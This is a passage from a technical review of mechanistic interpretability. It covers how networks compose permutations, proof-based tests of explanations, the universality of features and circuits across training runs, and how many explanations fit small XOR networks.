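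Later theory supports part of this account. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, under idealised training on all pairs. They proved that each neuron almost surely settles on one irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if that differs), that the neuron's coefficients are a single column times a single row, and that the coefficients of the three sets of weights are aligned. Wu and colleagues had observed the same properties in ReLU networks. The theorem does not show that the vectors form a ρ-set, the property that produces the cosets.

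### Proof as a test of an explanation

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that an incomplete explanation would not easily pass. They adopted one from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which introduced it using small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove it is accurate without running it on every input. The better the explanation, the less computation the proof needs or the higher the accuracy it guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

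The proof begins with an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Wu and colleagues calculate how far the correct answer leads every wrong answer in this network, and then an upper limit on how much the real network's deviations could reduce that lead. If the lead is 10 and the deviations can reduce it by at most 8, the real network must still answer correctly. The share of input pairs that pass this check is a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy, which holds even if the explanation is mistaken, although a mistaken explanation can make it too low to be useful.

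Checking every pair directly takes time proportional to the cube of the group's size. An idealised ρ-set network has the same lead on every pair, so checking one pair is enough to find it, and the whole proof takes time proportional to the square of the group's size.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. The ρ-set explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them, and a proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. The average guaranteed accuracy was 50.4 per cent, because the guarantees clustered near 100 per cent and at 0. The weights of another 45 networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the direction d varied between neurons, and in others, certain pairs of vectors were missing. Among the remaining 55, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7 per cent.

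The coset explanation gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0 per cent for every network. It requires a neuron's input to be zero when the product is in the coset, but does not specify how far from zero the input must be otherwise, or the exact outgoing weights. Wu and colleagues therefore had to assume the worst case for everything it left unspecified. They showed that a coset network would be perfectly accurate under some further conditions, but the trained networks did not meet them closely. The matrix explanation also gave no useful guarantee, because it treats the ReLU step as a black box.

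These zeros are weaker evidence than the high guarantees. Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal explanation into a proof themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. The coset account may therefore be true but incomplete. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported for single neurons, including the networks that the ρ-set account failed to explain. How the neurons work together in those networks remained unknown.

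The test is also limited so far. The ρ-set account failed for 48 per cent of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78 per cent of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects (those that an even number of swaps can produce). Even when the guarantee is high, a second explanation could support an equally good proof.

### Two algorithms for long sequences

With only two permutations, there is no choice about which to combine first. In a longer sequence, a network can work from left to right or combine neighbouring pairs and then combine the results, since both give the same answer. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) constructed networks of both kinds in *Sequential Group Composition*. A recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time, needs about k steps for k permutations, while a layered network that combines pairs needs about log₂ k layers.

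To find out which procedure transformers learn, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. The models had to give the correct arrangement after every step. The study found no evidence of the left-to-right procedure, or of one that computes the whole answer in a fixed number of layers. The models instead fell into two groups.

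The first group fits what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm. Each layer doubles the number of consecutive permutations combined, so the first layer produces pairs, the second groups of four and the third groups of eight. Seven layers are therefore enough for 100 permutations.

The second group fits the parity-associative algorithm, which first works out whether the overall permutation is even or odd. This depends only on the number of odd permutations in the sequence, not their order, so it is easy to compute. With three objects, parity narrows six possible arrangements to three. The network then works out the rest of the permutation in stages, much as in the associative algorithm.

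Li and colleagues told the two apart with several tests. In one, they changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored the original activations in one layer at a time, from the start of the sequence up to some position. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the arrangement or its parity from the activations.

| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
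| Restoring activations | The stretch that must be restored grows exponentially with depth | In middle layers, restoring part of the sequence can give an answer with the wrong parity |
| Probes | Parity is unreadable, or readable only in the last layer | Parity is readable in earlier layers |
| Longer sequences | Parity and full answer fail at the same length | Parity stays correct for longer than the full answer |
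| Attention | No heads that single out odd permutations | Early heads that attend to odd permutations |

The probes and the restored activations always placed a given model in the same group. The groups also differ in their errors on long sequences, so the distinction is more than a choice of description. Li and colleagues nevertheless warn that a model could pass all these tests and still work differently in detail. They leave the second stage of the parity-associative algorithm partly unspecified because models from different training runs seem to carry it out in different, rather fragile ways.

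Architecture and starting weights influenced which algorithm a model learned more than its size did. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative one if they had already been trained on text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Changing only the order of the training examples sometimes switched the algorithm. The researchers could also steer the choice by training models on another task first. Models that first learned to predict parity then used the parity-associative algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models with random weights always became associative if they first learned to predict the next item in artificial documents with recurring topics. The associative models generally learned faster and coped better with long sequences.

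### Networks that track only part of the answer

Parity is one of several shortcuts of this kind. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained transformers that reliably identified a class of possible answers but chose among its members almost at random. For example, the 12 even permutations of four objects fall into three classes of four. At positions 17 to 100, one transformer predicted the right class 99.96 per cent of the time and the right permutation 24.98 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing within the class.

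Recurrent networks also passed through partial stages during training, but with a wider range of classes, because they read left to right. Such a network can track object A alone through a series of shuffles, since A's current place and the next full permutation determine its new place. A network that merges two stretches cannot always do this. If the first stretch moves A from first place to second, knowing only where the second stretch sends the object in first place doesn't help locate A. All the partial classes that Zhang and Li found in standard transformers can be tracked by merging stretches. They treat this as an observation about training, not a limit on what transformers can do.

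In six recurrent networks trained on the even permutations of five objects, Zhang and Li found a stage that tracked the positions of two of the objects. These positions define 20 classes, and in four of the networks the average activations for the classes lay close to the corners of a regular dodecahedron. The inputs permuted these corners approximately as rotations would, so the corners form a ρ-set like those Wu and colleagues had found in networks that combine only two permutations.

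Zhang and Li then replaced the part of the activations that distinguishes the classes with the same part from another sequence. Over the next 50 positions, 90.0 to 99.9 per cent of the predictions fell in the class that the other sequence would have led to, given the remaining inputs. This test is more demanding than the interventions by Stander and colleagues because the coset account had to predict which of 20 classes each later answer would fall in, not only whether accuracy would survive. The result is strong evidence about what these networks keep track of, but it does not show how their weights carry out each update.

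## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same mechanism?

Researchers usually analyze one trained network and hope that what they find applies to others. On long sequences of permutations, GPT-2 models split evenly between two algorithms, so a finding about one model would fail to apply to another about half the time. For language models trained on ordinary text, nobody has a list of candidate algorithms, so researchers mostly compare the networks' parts and activations instead.

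### The universality hypothesis

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether networks trained separately on the same task learn the same representations. They tried to match neurons one to one, one to several, and group to group. They used all three because two networks can converge without any pair of neurons matching, if a group of neurons in one network represents the same information as a group in the other.

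Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed more broadly in *Zoom In* that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," which is now called the universality hypothesis. Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of it. In the weak version, networks converge on the same algorithms or patterns of computation but may encode them differently. In the strong version, the representations also converge on a shared standard form. If Clock and Pizza are two algorithms, they are a counterexample even to the weak version. The networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on permutations are evidence against only the strong version, because different runs learned different matrix representations but used them in a similar way.

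The best-known version of the strong form is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It predicts that representations become more alike as models get larger and train on more data. The evidence comes mostly from measuring how similar two models' representations are. Barez and colleagues consider the weak form better supported, and report that two 2026 studies, by Gröger and colleagues and by Koepke and colleagues, found such similarity results fragile.

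### What counts as a match

Every comparison of two networks ignores some differences. Suppose one network stores two uncorrelated quantities, x and y, with equal variance, each in its own neuron. Another stores (x + y)/√2 in one neuron and (x − y)/√2 in the other, which is the same as rotating the first network's activations by 45° and flipping an axis. No neuron in the second network has a correlation above 0.71 with x, so comparing single neurons gives only a partial match, while a comparison that allows rotations and reflections gives a perfect one.

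A third network stores x + y and y. A linear map can turn these into x and y by subtracting the second from the first, but a rotation can't, because rotations preserve lengths and angles. A comparison that allows any linear map would therefore match all three networks. It would also match a network that stores y so faintly that no later layer uses it, since a linear map can amplify a small signal by any amount.

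Which differences between two networks can be ignored depends on the part being compared. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations before that step generally changes the computation. In the residual stream, the surrounding weight matrices can undo a rotation, so the choice of axes is arbitrary, apart from some details of how transformers rescale their activations. It therefore makes sense to look for matching neurons in MLPs and for matches up to rotation in the residual stream.

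The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can have the same circuit in differently numbered heads. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways components of two networks might correspond. They might perform the same function, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

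Separately trained networks can develop similar attention heads at about the same point in training but in different positions. Trott measured how strongly attention heads attend to the token just before the current one, in nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models released for research. In every run, heads that did this appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their positions in the network varied much more than their timing.

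### Universal neurons

The strictest of these comparisons is between single neurons. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five GPT-2 Small models trained from different seeds. For each MLP neuron in one model, they found the neuron in another model with the most strongly correlated activations over 5 million tokens of text.

Among thousands of neurons, some correlations will be high by chance or because the two layers contain the same information in different mixtures. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the second model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation in the original search exceeded its best correlation in the repeated search by more than 0.5.

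| Training steps | Share of neurons above 0.4 | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At 300,000 steps, three-quarters of the way through training, about 2,100 of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 MLP neurons were universal by the main criterion. This criterion is weaker than the word "universal" suggests, because a neuron needs a counterpart in only one of the four other models. Over 80 per cent of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers the share was over 90 per cent.

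Nandan and colleagues also found that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, the second result means that GPT-2 can do without 94 per cent of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe without a replication. Zeroing universal neurons had a far larger effect in the first layer than in other layers, so the overall result may mostly reflect that layer's importance.

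The small fraction of universal neurons is evidence against a version of the strong form in which networks share individual neurons. The networks may still share features, since a feature can be spread over many neurons.

### Features that match after a rotation

Researchers often look for shared features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder detects which features are present, and its decoder stores each feature's direction. If two networks have the same features in the same coordinates, an autoencoder trained on one should work on the other.

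McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models, trained from different seeds, and on several copies of a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets. McCann scored reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. When an autoencoder trained on one Pythia model's activations reconstructed another model's, the score fell as low as −2.11.

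McCann then found the rotation that best aligned the two models' activations on one batch of text. After this rotation, the same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations were large and statistically indistinguishable from random ones, as expected if the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary and differ between training runs. McCann concludes that features are universal only up to rotation, meaning that two networks have the same features if some rotation maps one network's feature directions onto the other's.

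The recovery is weaker evidence for shared features than it appears. In the bracket networks, the autoencoder also scored 0.94 to 0.98 when reconstructing random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation that aligned only the overall spread of two models' activations could therefore produce a high score.

A better test is whether each feature activates on the same tokens in both models. In the Pythia models, the average correlation was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. By this measure, the rotation uncovers a real similarity, but many features still behave differently.

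McCann also found that, in the middle layers, at least 99 per cent of decoder directions had a close counterpart in another model's autoencoder without any rotation, which is hard to reconcile with random rotations. The average cosine was 0.91 to 0.93 (1 means the same direction), whereas two random directions in the 512-dimensional residual stream would typically have a cosine of about 0.04. Perhaps the autoencoders started training from the same random directions and many features stayed near them, in which case the counterparts are not evidence about the language models.

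The bracket networks also show that networks with similar activations can divide a computation differently among their components. McCann aligned the weights of two networks as closely as possible, then used the effect of removing each component from one network to predict the effect of removing its counterpart from the other. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.52 to 0.69, although the networks behaved almost identically.

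### Algorithmic cores

Most of a network's activations may have little to do with a given task, so comparing all of them can miss a similarity in the part the task depends on. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) tries to isolate that part before comparing networks. Schiffman defines an algorithmic core as a small set of directions in a network's activations that is necessary and sufficient for a task and recurs across separately trained networks.

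Schiffman borrows from control theory the idea of keeping only directions that both respond to the input and affect the output. For linear systems, all the smallest systems that produce a given input-output behaviour are the same apart from a change of coordinates. Moore proved a similar result for finite machines, where the smallest machine is unique apart from its labels, but no such theorem covers transformers.

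Suppose a layer's activations have three directions. The first varies widely across inputs, but later layers don't use it. The second would strongly affect the output if it changed, but it has the same value on every input. The third varies and affects the output, so it is the only one that belongs in the core. A standard search for the directions that vary most would pick the first.

To apply this to a real layer, Schiffman records its activations on many inputs in a matrix H, with one row per input and the average subtracted. A second matrix, J, records how much each output would change if each activation changed slightly. Singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into patterns and ranks them by strength, is then applied to their product:

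H Jᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ.

The core is the subspace spanned by Hᵀ U_r, where U_r contains the r strongest patterns. If the core is identified correctly, keeping only the core should preserve performance, and removing it should reduce performance to about chance.

The simplest test uses sequences that move around a cycle of four states. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.75 and otherwise advances, so the best possible predictor is right 75 per cent of the time. Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds and extracted a three-dimensional core from the 64 dimensions of each. All three kept their accuracy of 74.8 per cent when only the core was left, and fell to between 24 and 26 per cent when it was removed.

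The three cores point in almost unrelated directions. Their overlap was between 0.02 and 0.04, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular sets of directions to 1 for identical ones. Random three-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 3/64 on average, or about 0.05, so training did not push the networks towards common directions.

However, the cores nearly coincide after a linear map. Schiffman used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pair of combinations, one from each core's coordinates, that correlate most strongly, then the next most strongly correlated pair, and so on. The average correlation was close to 0.99 in the paper's text and about 0.98 according to the values in its appendix.

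Schiffman also fitted a matrix A to predict each core's next state z from its current one:

z_{t+1} ≈ A z_t.

The eigenvalues of such a matrix describe how it stretches and rotates the states it acts on. They do not depend on the choice of coordinates, so they allow a fair comparison of cores that point in different directions. Apart from the eigenvalue of 1 that every such chain has, the chain's eigenvalues are 0.75 + 0.25i, 0.75 − 0.25i and 0.5. The three networks matched the first two to two decimal places and had 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 in place of 0.5.

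Three two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 53 developed cores at about the time they began to generalise. For each network, Schiffman fitted a matrix that turns the average core activation for the answer c into the average for c + 1. At the same point in training, the matrix's eigenvalues moved onto the unit circle, so the matrix acts as a rotation. Each pair of these eigenvalues corresponds to a frequency k and a rotation by the angle w_k. All three networks therefore placed the answers on circles, but they used different frequencies.

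With continued weight decay, which penalises large weights, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after the networks had generalised, the cores stayed small. Weight decay enlarges the cores because it penalises squared weights, so the total penalty is lower when the computation is spread over more frequencies. If one frequency with strength 1 would work as well as two with strength ½, the single frequency has a penalty of 1, while the two have a penalty of ¼ each, or ½ in total.

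In general, the network has to minimise

Σ α_k² subject to Σ α_k (1 − cos w_k) ≥ δ,

where α_k is the strength of frequency k, 1 − cos w_k is the lead that it gives the right answer over the number next to it, and δ is the lead required. In the cheapest solution, each α_k is proportional to 1 − cos w_k, so every frequency takes part. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of p, but these results suggest that it also depends on how long training continues.

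By the same reasoning, a larger p should shorten the delay between memorising and generalising, because it offers more interchangeable frequencies. A larger p did shorten the delay in Schiffman's experiments with p from 31 to 101, and networks with p of 17 or less did not generalise within 50,000 steps.

Schiffman then studied subject-verb agreement, looking for cores in six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and three sizes of GPT-2. The prompts were phrases such as "The key to the cabinets", after which the verb should be singular. In each model, the core in the late layers was a single axis, with singular subjects towards one end and plural subjects towards the other.

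The agreement score is the probability that a model favours plural verbs more after a random plural subject than after a random singular one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Intervention | Score across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| Keep only the axis | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Remove the axis | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| Reverse the axis | 0.02 to 0.09 |

Removing the axis pushes the score far below chance, probably because the models then make the verb agree with the distracting noun in these prompts ("cabinets"), which always has the opposite number. When Schiffman reversed the axis while the models wrote freely, they produced phrases like "all men is created equal". The prompts' positions along the axis also correlated across models, at 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 across families.

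### Shared information or a shared algorithm?

Two networks can match up to a linear map and still run different algorithms. For example, the machine that multiplies 100 by 101 and the one that adds up a hundred columns of 101 would match just before the final halving, where both hold 10,100. Conversely, a network that stores an angle and one that stores its sine and cosine contain the same information, but no linear map turns the angle into its sine and cosine.

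The results for the four-state chain mostly concern what information the networks represent. Predicting the next state requires only the current state, and three dimensions are enough to distinguish four states. If two networks cleanly record the current state in three dimensions, their representations will therefore match up to a linear map, however the networks use that information afterwards.

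The eigenvalues are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they seem. As a network reads a sequence, its core changes in response to each new state, which the chain generates. If the core records the current state, a matrix fitted to these changes will have roughly the chain's eigenvalues, even if the network does nothing that resembles applying the matrix.

Schiffman's controls do show that training makes a difference. The two highest canonical correlations between different networks were already 0.89 and 0.65 for random three-dimensional subspaces, and 0.90 and 0.79 for cores from untrained networks. The third was 0.95 for trained cores, but only 0.45 for untrained cores and 0.16 for random subspaces. So trained networks isolate the complete current state, and the ablations show that they use it.

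A similar limit applies to modular addition. A network that receives a and b never has to add 1, so the fitted rotation describes how its answers are arranged, not a step it performs. Clock and Pizza both arrange the answers on circles, so both would pass this test. In the language models, the agreement axis encodes only whether the subject is singular or plural, and models that compute this differently could share the axis.

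The cores are still better evidence than similarity alone, because interventions show that each network depends on the information in its core. To find out whether two networks also share an algorithm, researchers have to compare several stages of the computation and how they connect. Most attempts to do this in language models have used one small task.

### The same sentence in GPT-2 and Pythia

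In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a language model should continue a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs this task in GPT-2 Small. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the output.

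*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium and used it to predict the effect of an intervention on another task. In that task, the model had to name the colour of one of several objects listed in a prompt. It always chose a colour from the list, but chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. Its name movers were active, but its inhibition heads gave them no useful signal.

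The researchers forced four heads to attend to the wrong colours: three inhibition heads and one that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes. When they intervened on the inhibition heads alone, accuracy was 81.5 per cent and the name movers paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit predicts. This is good evidence that the two GPT-2 models share a mechanism, because a description of the smaller model correctly predicted how an intervention would change the larger one.

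*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied the task in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, throughout their training on 300 billion tokens. Individual heads changed roles. In the smallest model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one after 30 billion, while other heads took over. But the overall procedure stayed the same, in that each step continued to account for a large share of the model's performance, generally more than half.

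The procedure was also similar across sizes, though the smallest model relied on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token, instead of heads that detect duplicate names directly. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. All their models come from one family with a common design and the same training data, so the result does not show that models from other families would use a similar procedure.

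The Pythia circuit differs from the GPT-2 circuit in one respect. Both contain copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a word the model is about to predict if that word already appears in the text. In GPT-2 Small, these heads lower the score of the correct name, which makes the model worse at the task. In Pythia, both names already have high scores before these heads act, and the heads mostly lower the score of the repeated name, which helps the model predict the correct one.

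Whether the two families use different algorithms depends on how finely one describes the circuits. The heads follow much the same rule in both families, but they receive different inputs and have opposite effects on the answer. The families therefore nearly share an algorithm if an algorithm is just a list of what each kind of head does, but not if it also specifies which steps bring the model closer to the right answer.

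Schiffman found a coarser similarity in the six models from the agreement experiment, which do not include Pythia. Each had a core at the repeated name and another at the end of the sentence. Reversing either core made the models choose the wrong name. Across the two cores, 6 to 51 dimensions were enough to preserve the behaviour, but disrupting it required removing 16 to 143.

Schiffman then fitted a linear map from the first core to the second in each model. After an intervention on the first core, a model's own map predicted on average 77 per cent of the resulting change in the second core. A map fitted to another model predicted 60 per cent after the two models' coordinates were aligned. This test comes closer to comparing algorithms than the earlier matches do, because it concerns how one stage affects the next. However, it leaves out the heads that connect the two stages, and GPT-2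 and Pythia differ in those heads.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, and two researchers may describe the same circuit differently. Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two networks run the same algorithm without first working out what that algorithm is. They call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice, they generate many implementations from each network and check whether the two collections can be told apart.

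To generate implementations from a language model, they alter components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Each round of the test uses two variants of each network and makes two comparisons. One asks whether a variant of the first network has activations closer to those of its sibling than to those of a variant of the second network. The other asks the same question with the networks' roles exchanged. "Close" here means that a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other with little error. If siblings are closer in s of the 2n comparisons over n rounds, the score, called congruity, is

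1 − |s/n − 1|.

When the networks are indistinguishable, siblings are closer in about half of the comparisons, so s is about n and the congruity is about 1. When siblings are always closer, s is 2n and the congruity is 0. For example, if siblings are closer in 13 of 20 comparisons, the congruity is 0.7.

The test improves on directly comparing two networks because it accounts for how much activations vary when the algorithm stays the same. Its weakness is that it adds the two kinds of comparison. If one network's variants are tightly clustered in the middle of the other's widely scattered variants, siblings could always be closer for the first network and never for the second. The score would then be 1, even though the two collections are plainly different.

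Sun and Toneva first checked the method on their six hand-coded solutions to the permutation-detection task, with 100 variants of each. Variants of the same solution had high congruity, as expected. They then applied the method to the IOI task, using 10 variants of each language model and 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two families.

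This agrees with the circuits that researchers had traced by hand, but GPT-2 and Pythia differ in their training data and in details of their design. Either difference could make their activations easy to tell apart even if their algorithms were the same. The variants of the hand-coded solutions had different architectures, which guards against part of this problem. But the researchers constrained each variant to follow a chosen procedure, whereas GPT-2 and Pythia developed their own during training. Congruity was also unexpectedly high between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium, and between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 Small. Sun and Toneva suggest that the name movers in each pair may have similar representations, but they do not know.

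They also prove bounds that relate the difference between two explanations to the difference between the networks' representations. The upper bound grows with the variety of networks that can implement each explanation. Similar representations are therefore good evidence of a shared algorithm when the explanation is detailed and few networks can implement it. They are much weaker evidence when the explanation is abstract, such as "find the repeated name and output the other", because very different networks can implement it.

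## How many algorithms fit one small network?

Sun and Toneva's congruity test compares two networks without identifying the algorithm either one runs. To identify an algorithm, a researcher has to choose among all the descriptions that fit a single network. For a very small network, a computer can check every candidate description and count how many fit.

XOR suits this purpose because it has only four possible inputs. Consider a hand-built network with four hidden ReLU neurons, divided into two halves:

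counting half = ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1)

difference half = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

The counting half adds the inputs and cancels the total if both are 1. The difference half measures how far apart the inputs are. Both give the right answer on all four inputs, and the network outputs their average. If either half is deleted, the output is 0.5 when it should be true and 0 when it should be false, so the remaining half still classifies every input correctly if any output above 0.25 counts as "true".

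One researcher could therefore delete the difference half and report that the network counts its inputs, while another could delete the counting half and report that the network compares them. Each description is true of part of the network and would be wrong only if presented as a description of the whole. This makes the two easier to reconcile than different descriptions of the same neurons.

### Two readings of the same neurons

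The blog post *Paper Spotlight* (2025) adapts an example from the work of Méloux and colleagues. The network has three hidden neurons, h₁, h₂ and h₃, whose activations are always very close to 0 or 1. Neuron h₁ copies the input x, h₂ copies the input y, and h₃ turns on only when both inputs are 1. The output neuron turns on when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is greater than ½.

Two imaginary students, Alice and Bob, each look for logical variables in the hidden layer. Alice subtracts h₃ from each of the other neurons. Bob uses 1 − h₃ and h₁ + h₂ − h₃.

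| x, y | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Alice: h₁ − h₃ | Alice: h₂ − h₃ | Bob: 1 − h₃ | Bob: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Alice's variables mean "x but not y" and "y but not x". Their sum is h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, so the output neuron turns on when at least one of them is 1, which makes it an OR gate. Bob's variables mean "not both" and "at least one". Their sum is 1 more than Alice's, so the output neuron turns on when the sum exceeds 1½, which requires both to be 1 and makes the same neuron an AND gate for Bob.

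Alice's variables single out the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), while Bob's single out (1, 1) and (0, 0). No relabelling turns one grouping into the other, so the two readings differ by more than an exchange of "true" and "false".

A sceptic could object that both students have invented a step. In terms of individual neurons, the output neuron follows one rule and turns on when h₁ or h₂ is on and h₃ is off. The network applies this rule in a single sum, but Alice and Bob split it into two stages in different ways. I think this objection works for the three-neuron network, but it depends on single neurons being the right units. Researchers who study larger networks often read variables from combinations of neurons, as Alice and Bob did, because features can spread over many neurons.

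### When two explanations conflict

Having several explanations for one network is not always a problem. Sun and Toneva point out that every circuit is trivially an explanation of itself, and that a researcher can get further explanations by choosing a different level of abstraction. The rule for the three neurons and Alice's formula do not conflict, because they are on different levels.

However, Alice and Bob give incompatible explanations under the definition Méloux and colleagues use. Both describe the output neuron as a single gate with two inputs, but they disagree about which gate it is. Two researchers who agree on Alice's formula but locate "x but not y" in different neurons also give incompatible explanations.

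### Three tests of an explanation

**Circuit error** is the share of inputs on which a circuit, with the rest of the network removed, gives a different answer from the full network. In the averaging network, each half has a circuit error of zero. An empty circuit, which always outputs 0, has an error of one half.

A **consistent mapping** is an alignment map that, for every input, translates the network activation matched to each of the algorithm's variables into the value that variable takes when the algorithm runs. The table shows that Alice's and Bob's mappings are both consistent. Testing for consistency uses only activations that occur when the network runs normally.

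**Interchange intervention accuracy** (IIA) is the share of all ordered pairs of inputs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the same intervention on both. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) defined it in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Each pair consists of a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the base but replaces the activations that represent one variable with those from the source, then makes the same replacement in the algorithm.

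Their example is a network that computes AND with two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.45x + 0.05y

h₂ = 0.05x + 0.5y.

The output is true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The proposed algorithm copies x into one variable and y into another, then applies AND to the two copies. The researchers align the first variable with h₁ and the second with h₂.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping the variable for x sets the algorithm's copy of x to 1 and leaves its copy of y at 1, so the algorithm outputs true. In the network, h₁ takes its source value of 0.45 and h₂ keeps its value of 0.5. The sum is 0.95, so the network outputs false. The network normally gets (1, 1) right only because each neuron receives an extra 0.05 from the other input, and the swap removes this extra.

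There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which makes 32 swaps. The network and the algorithm disagree after six of them, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25 per cent. Yet the network answers every input correctly, and a cut-off of 0.25 on each neuron gives a consistent mapping, so IIA can reveal a mismatch that the other two tests miss.

It does not distinguish Alice's reading from Bob's. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and we transfer Alice's first variable by changing h₁ from 0 to 1. Both of Alice's variables are now 1, a combination that no input produces. Her OR gate gives 1, and so does the network, because h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is 2. Bob's AND gate likewise matches the network for all four combinations of his variables. Both readings have an IIA of 100 per cent if each student changes one variable and holds the other fixed.

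### Searching from either end

Researchers can look for an explanation in two orders, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what" and "what-then-where".

In the circuit-first strategy, researchers find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what it computes. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit of a small network, kept those with zero circuit error, and listed every consistent way to read each one as a set of logic gates.

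In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for a part of the network that could implement it. To do this, Méloux and colleagues searched for mappings from the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons and kept those with perfect IIA. They counted only minimal mappings, so adding unnecessary neurons to a successful mapping did not count as a new one.

Most work on modular addition and language models has combined these strategies less systematically. A researcher typically finds one circuit, or thinks of one algorithm, and stops when it passes the tests. An exhaustive search shows how many others would also pass.

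### The counts

Méloux and colleagues trained a network on XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network has 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to choose which ones to keep. In the circuit-first search, they found 85 circuits with zero error. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, which makes about 45,500 circuit-reading pairs in total. In the algorithm-first search, they tested just two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings.

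Ambiguity appeared at every stage. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour, individual circuits had more than one interpretation, multiple algorithms aligned with the network, and a single algorithm aligned with several places in it.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had only one minimal mapping.

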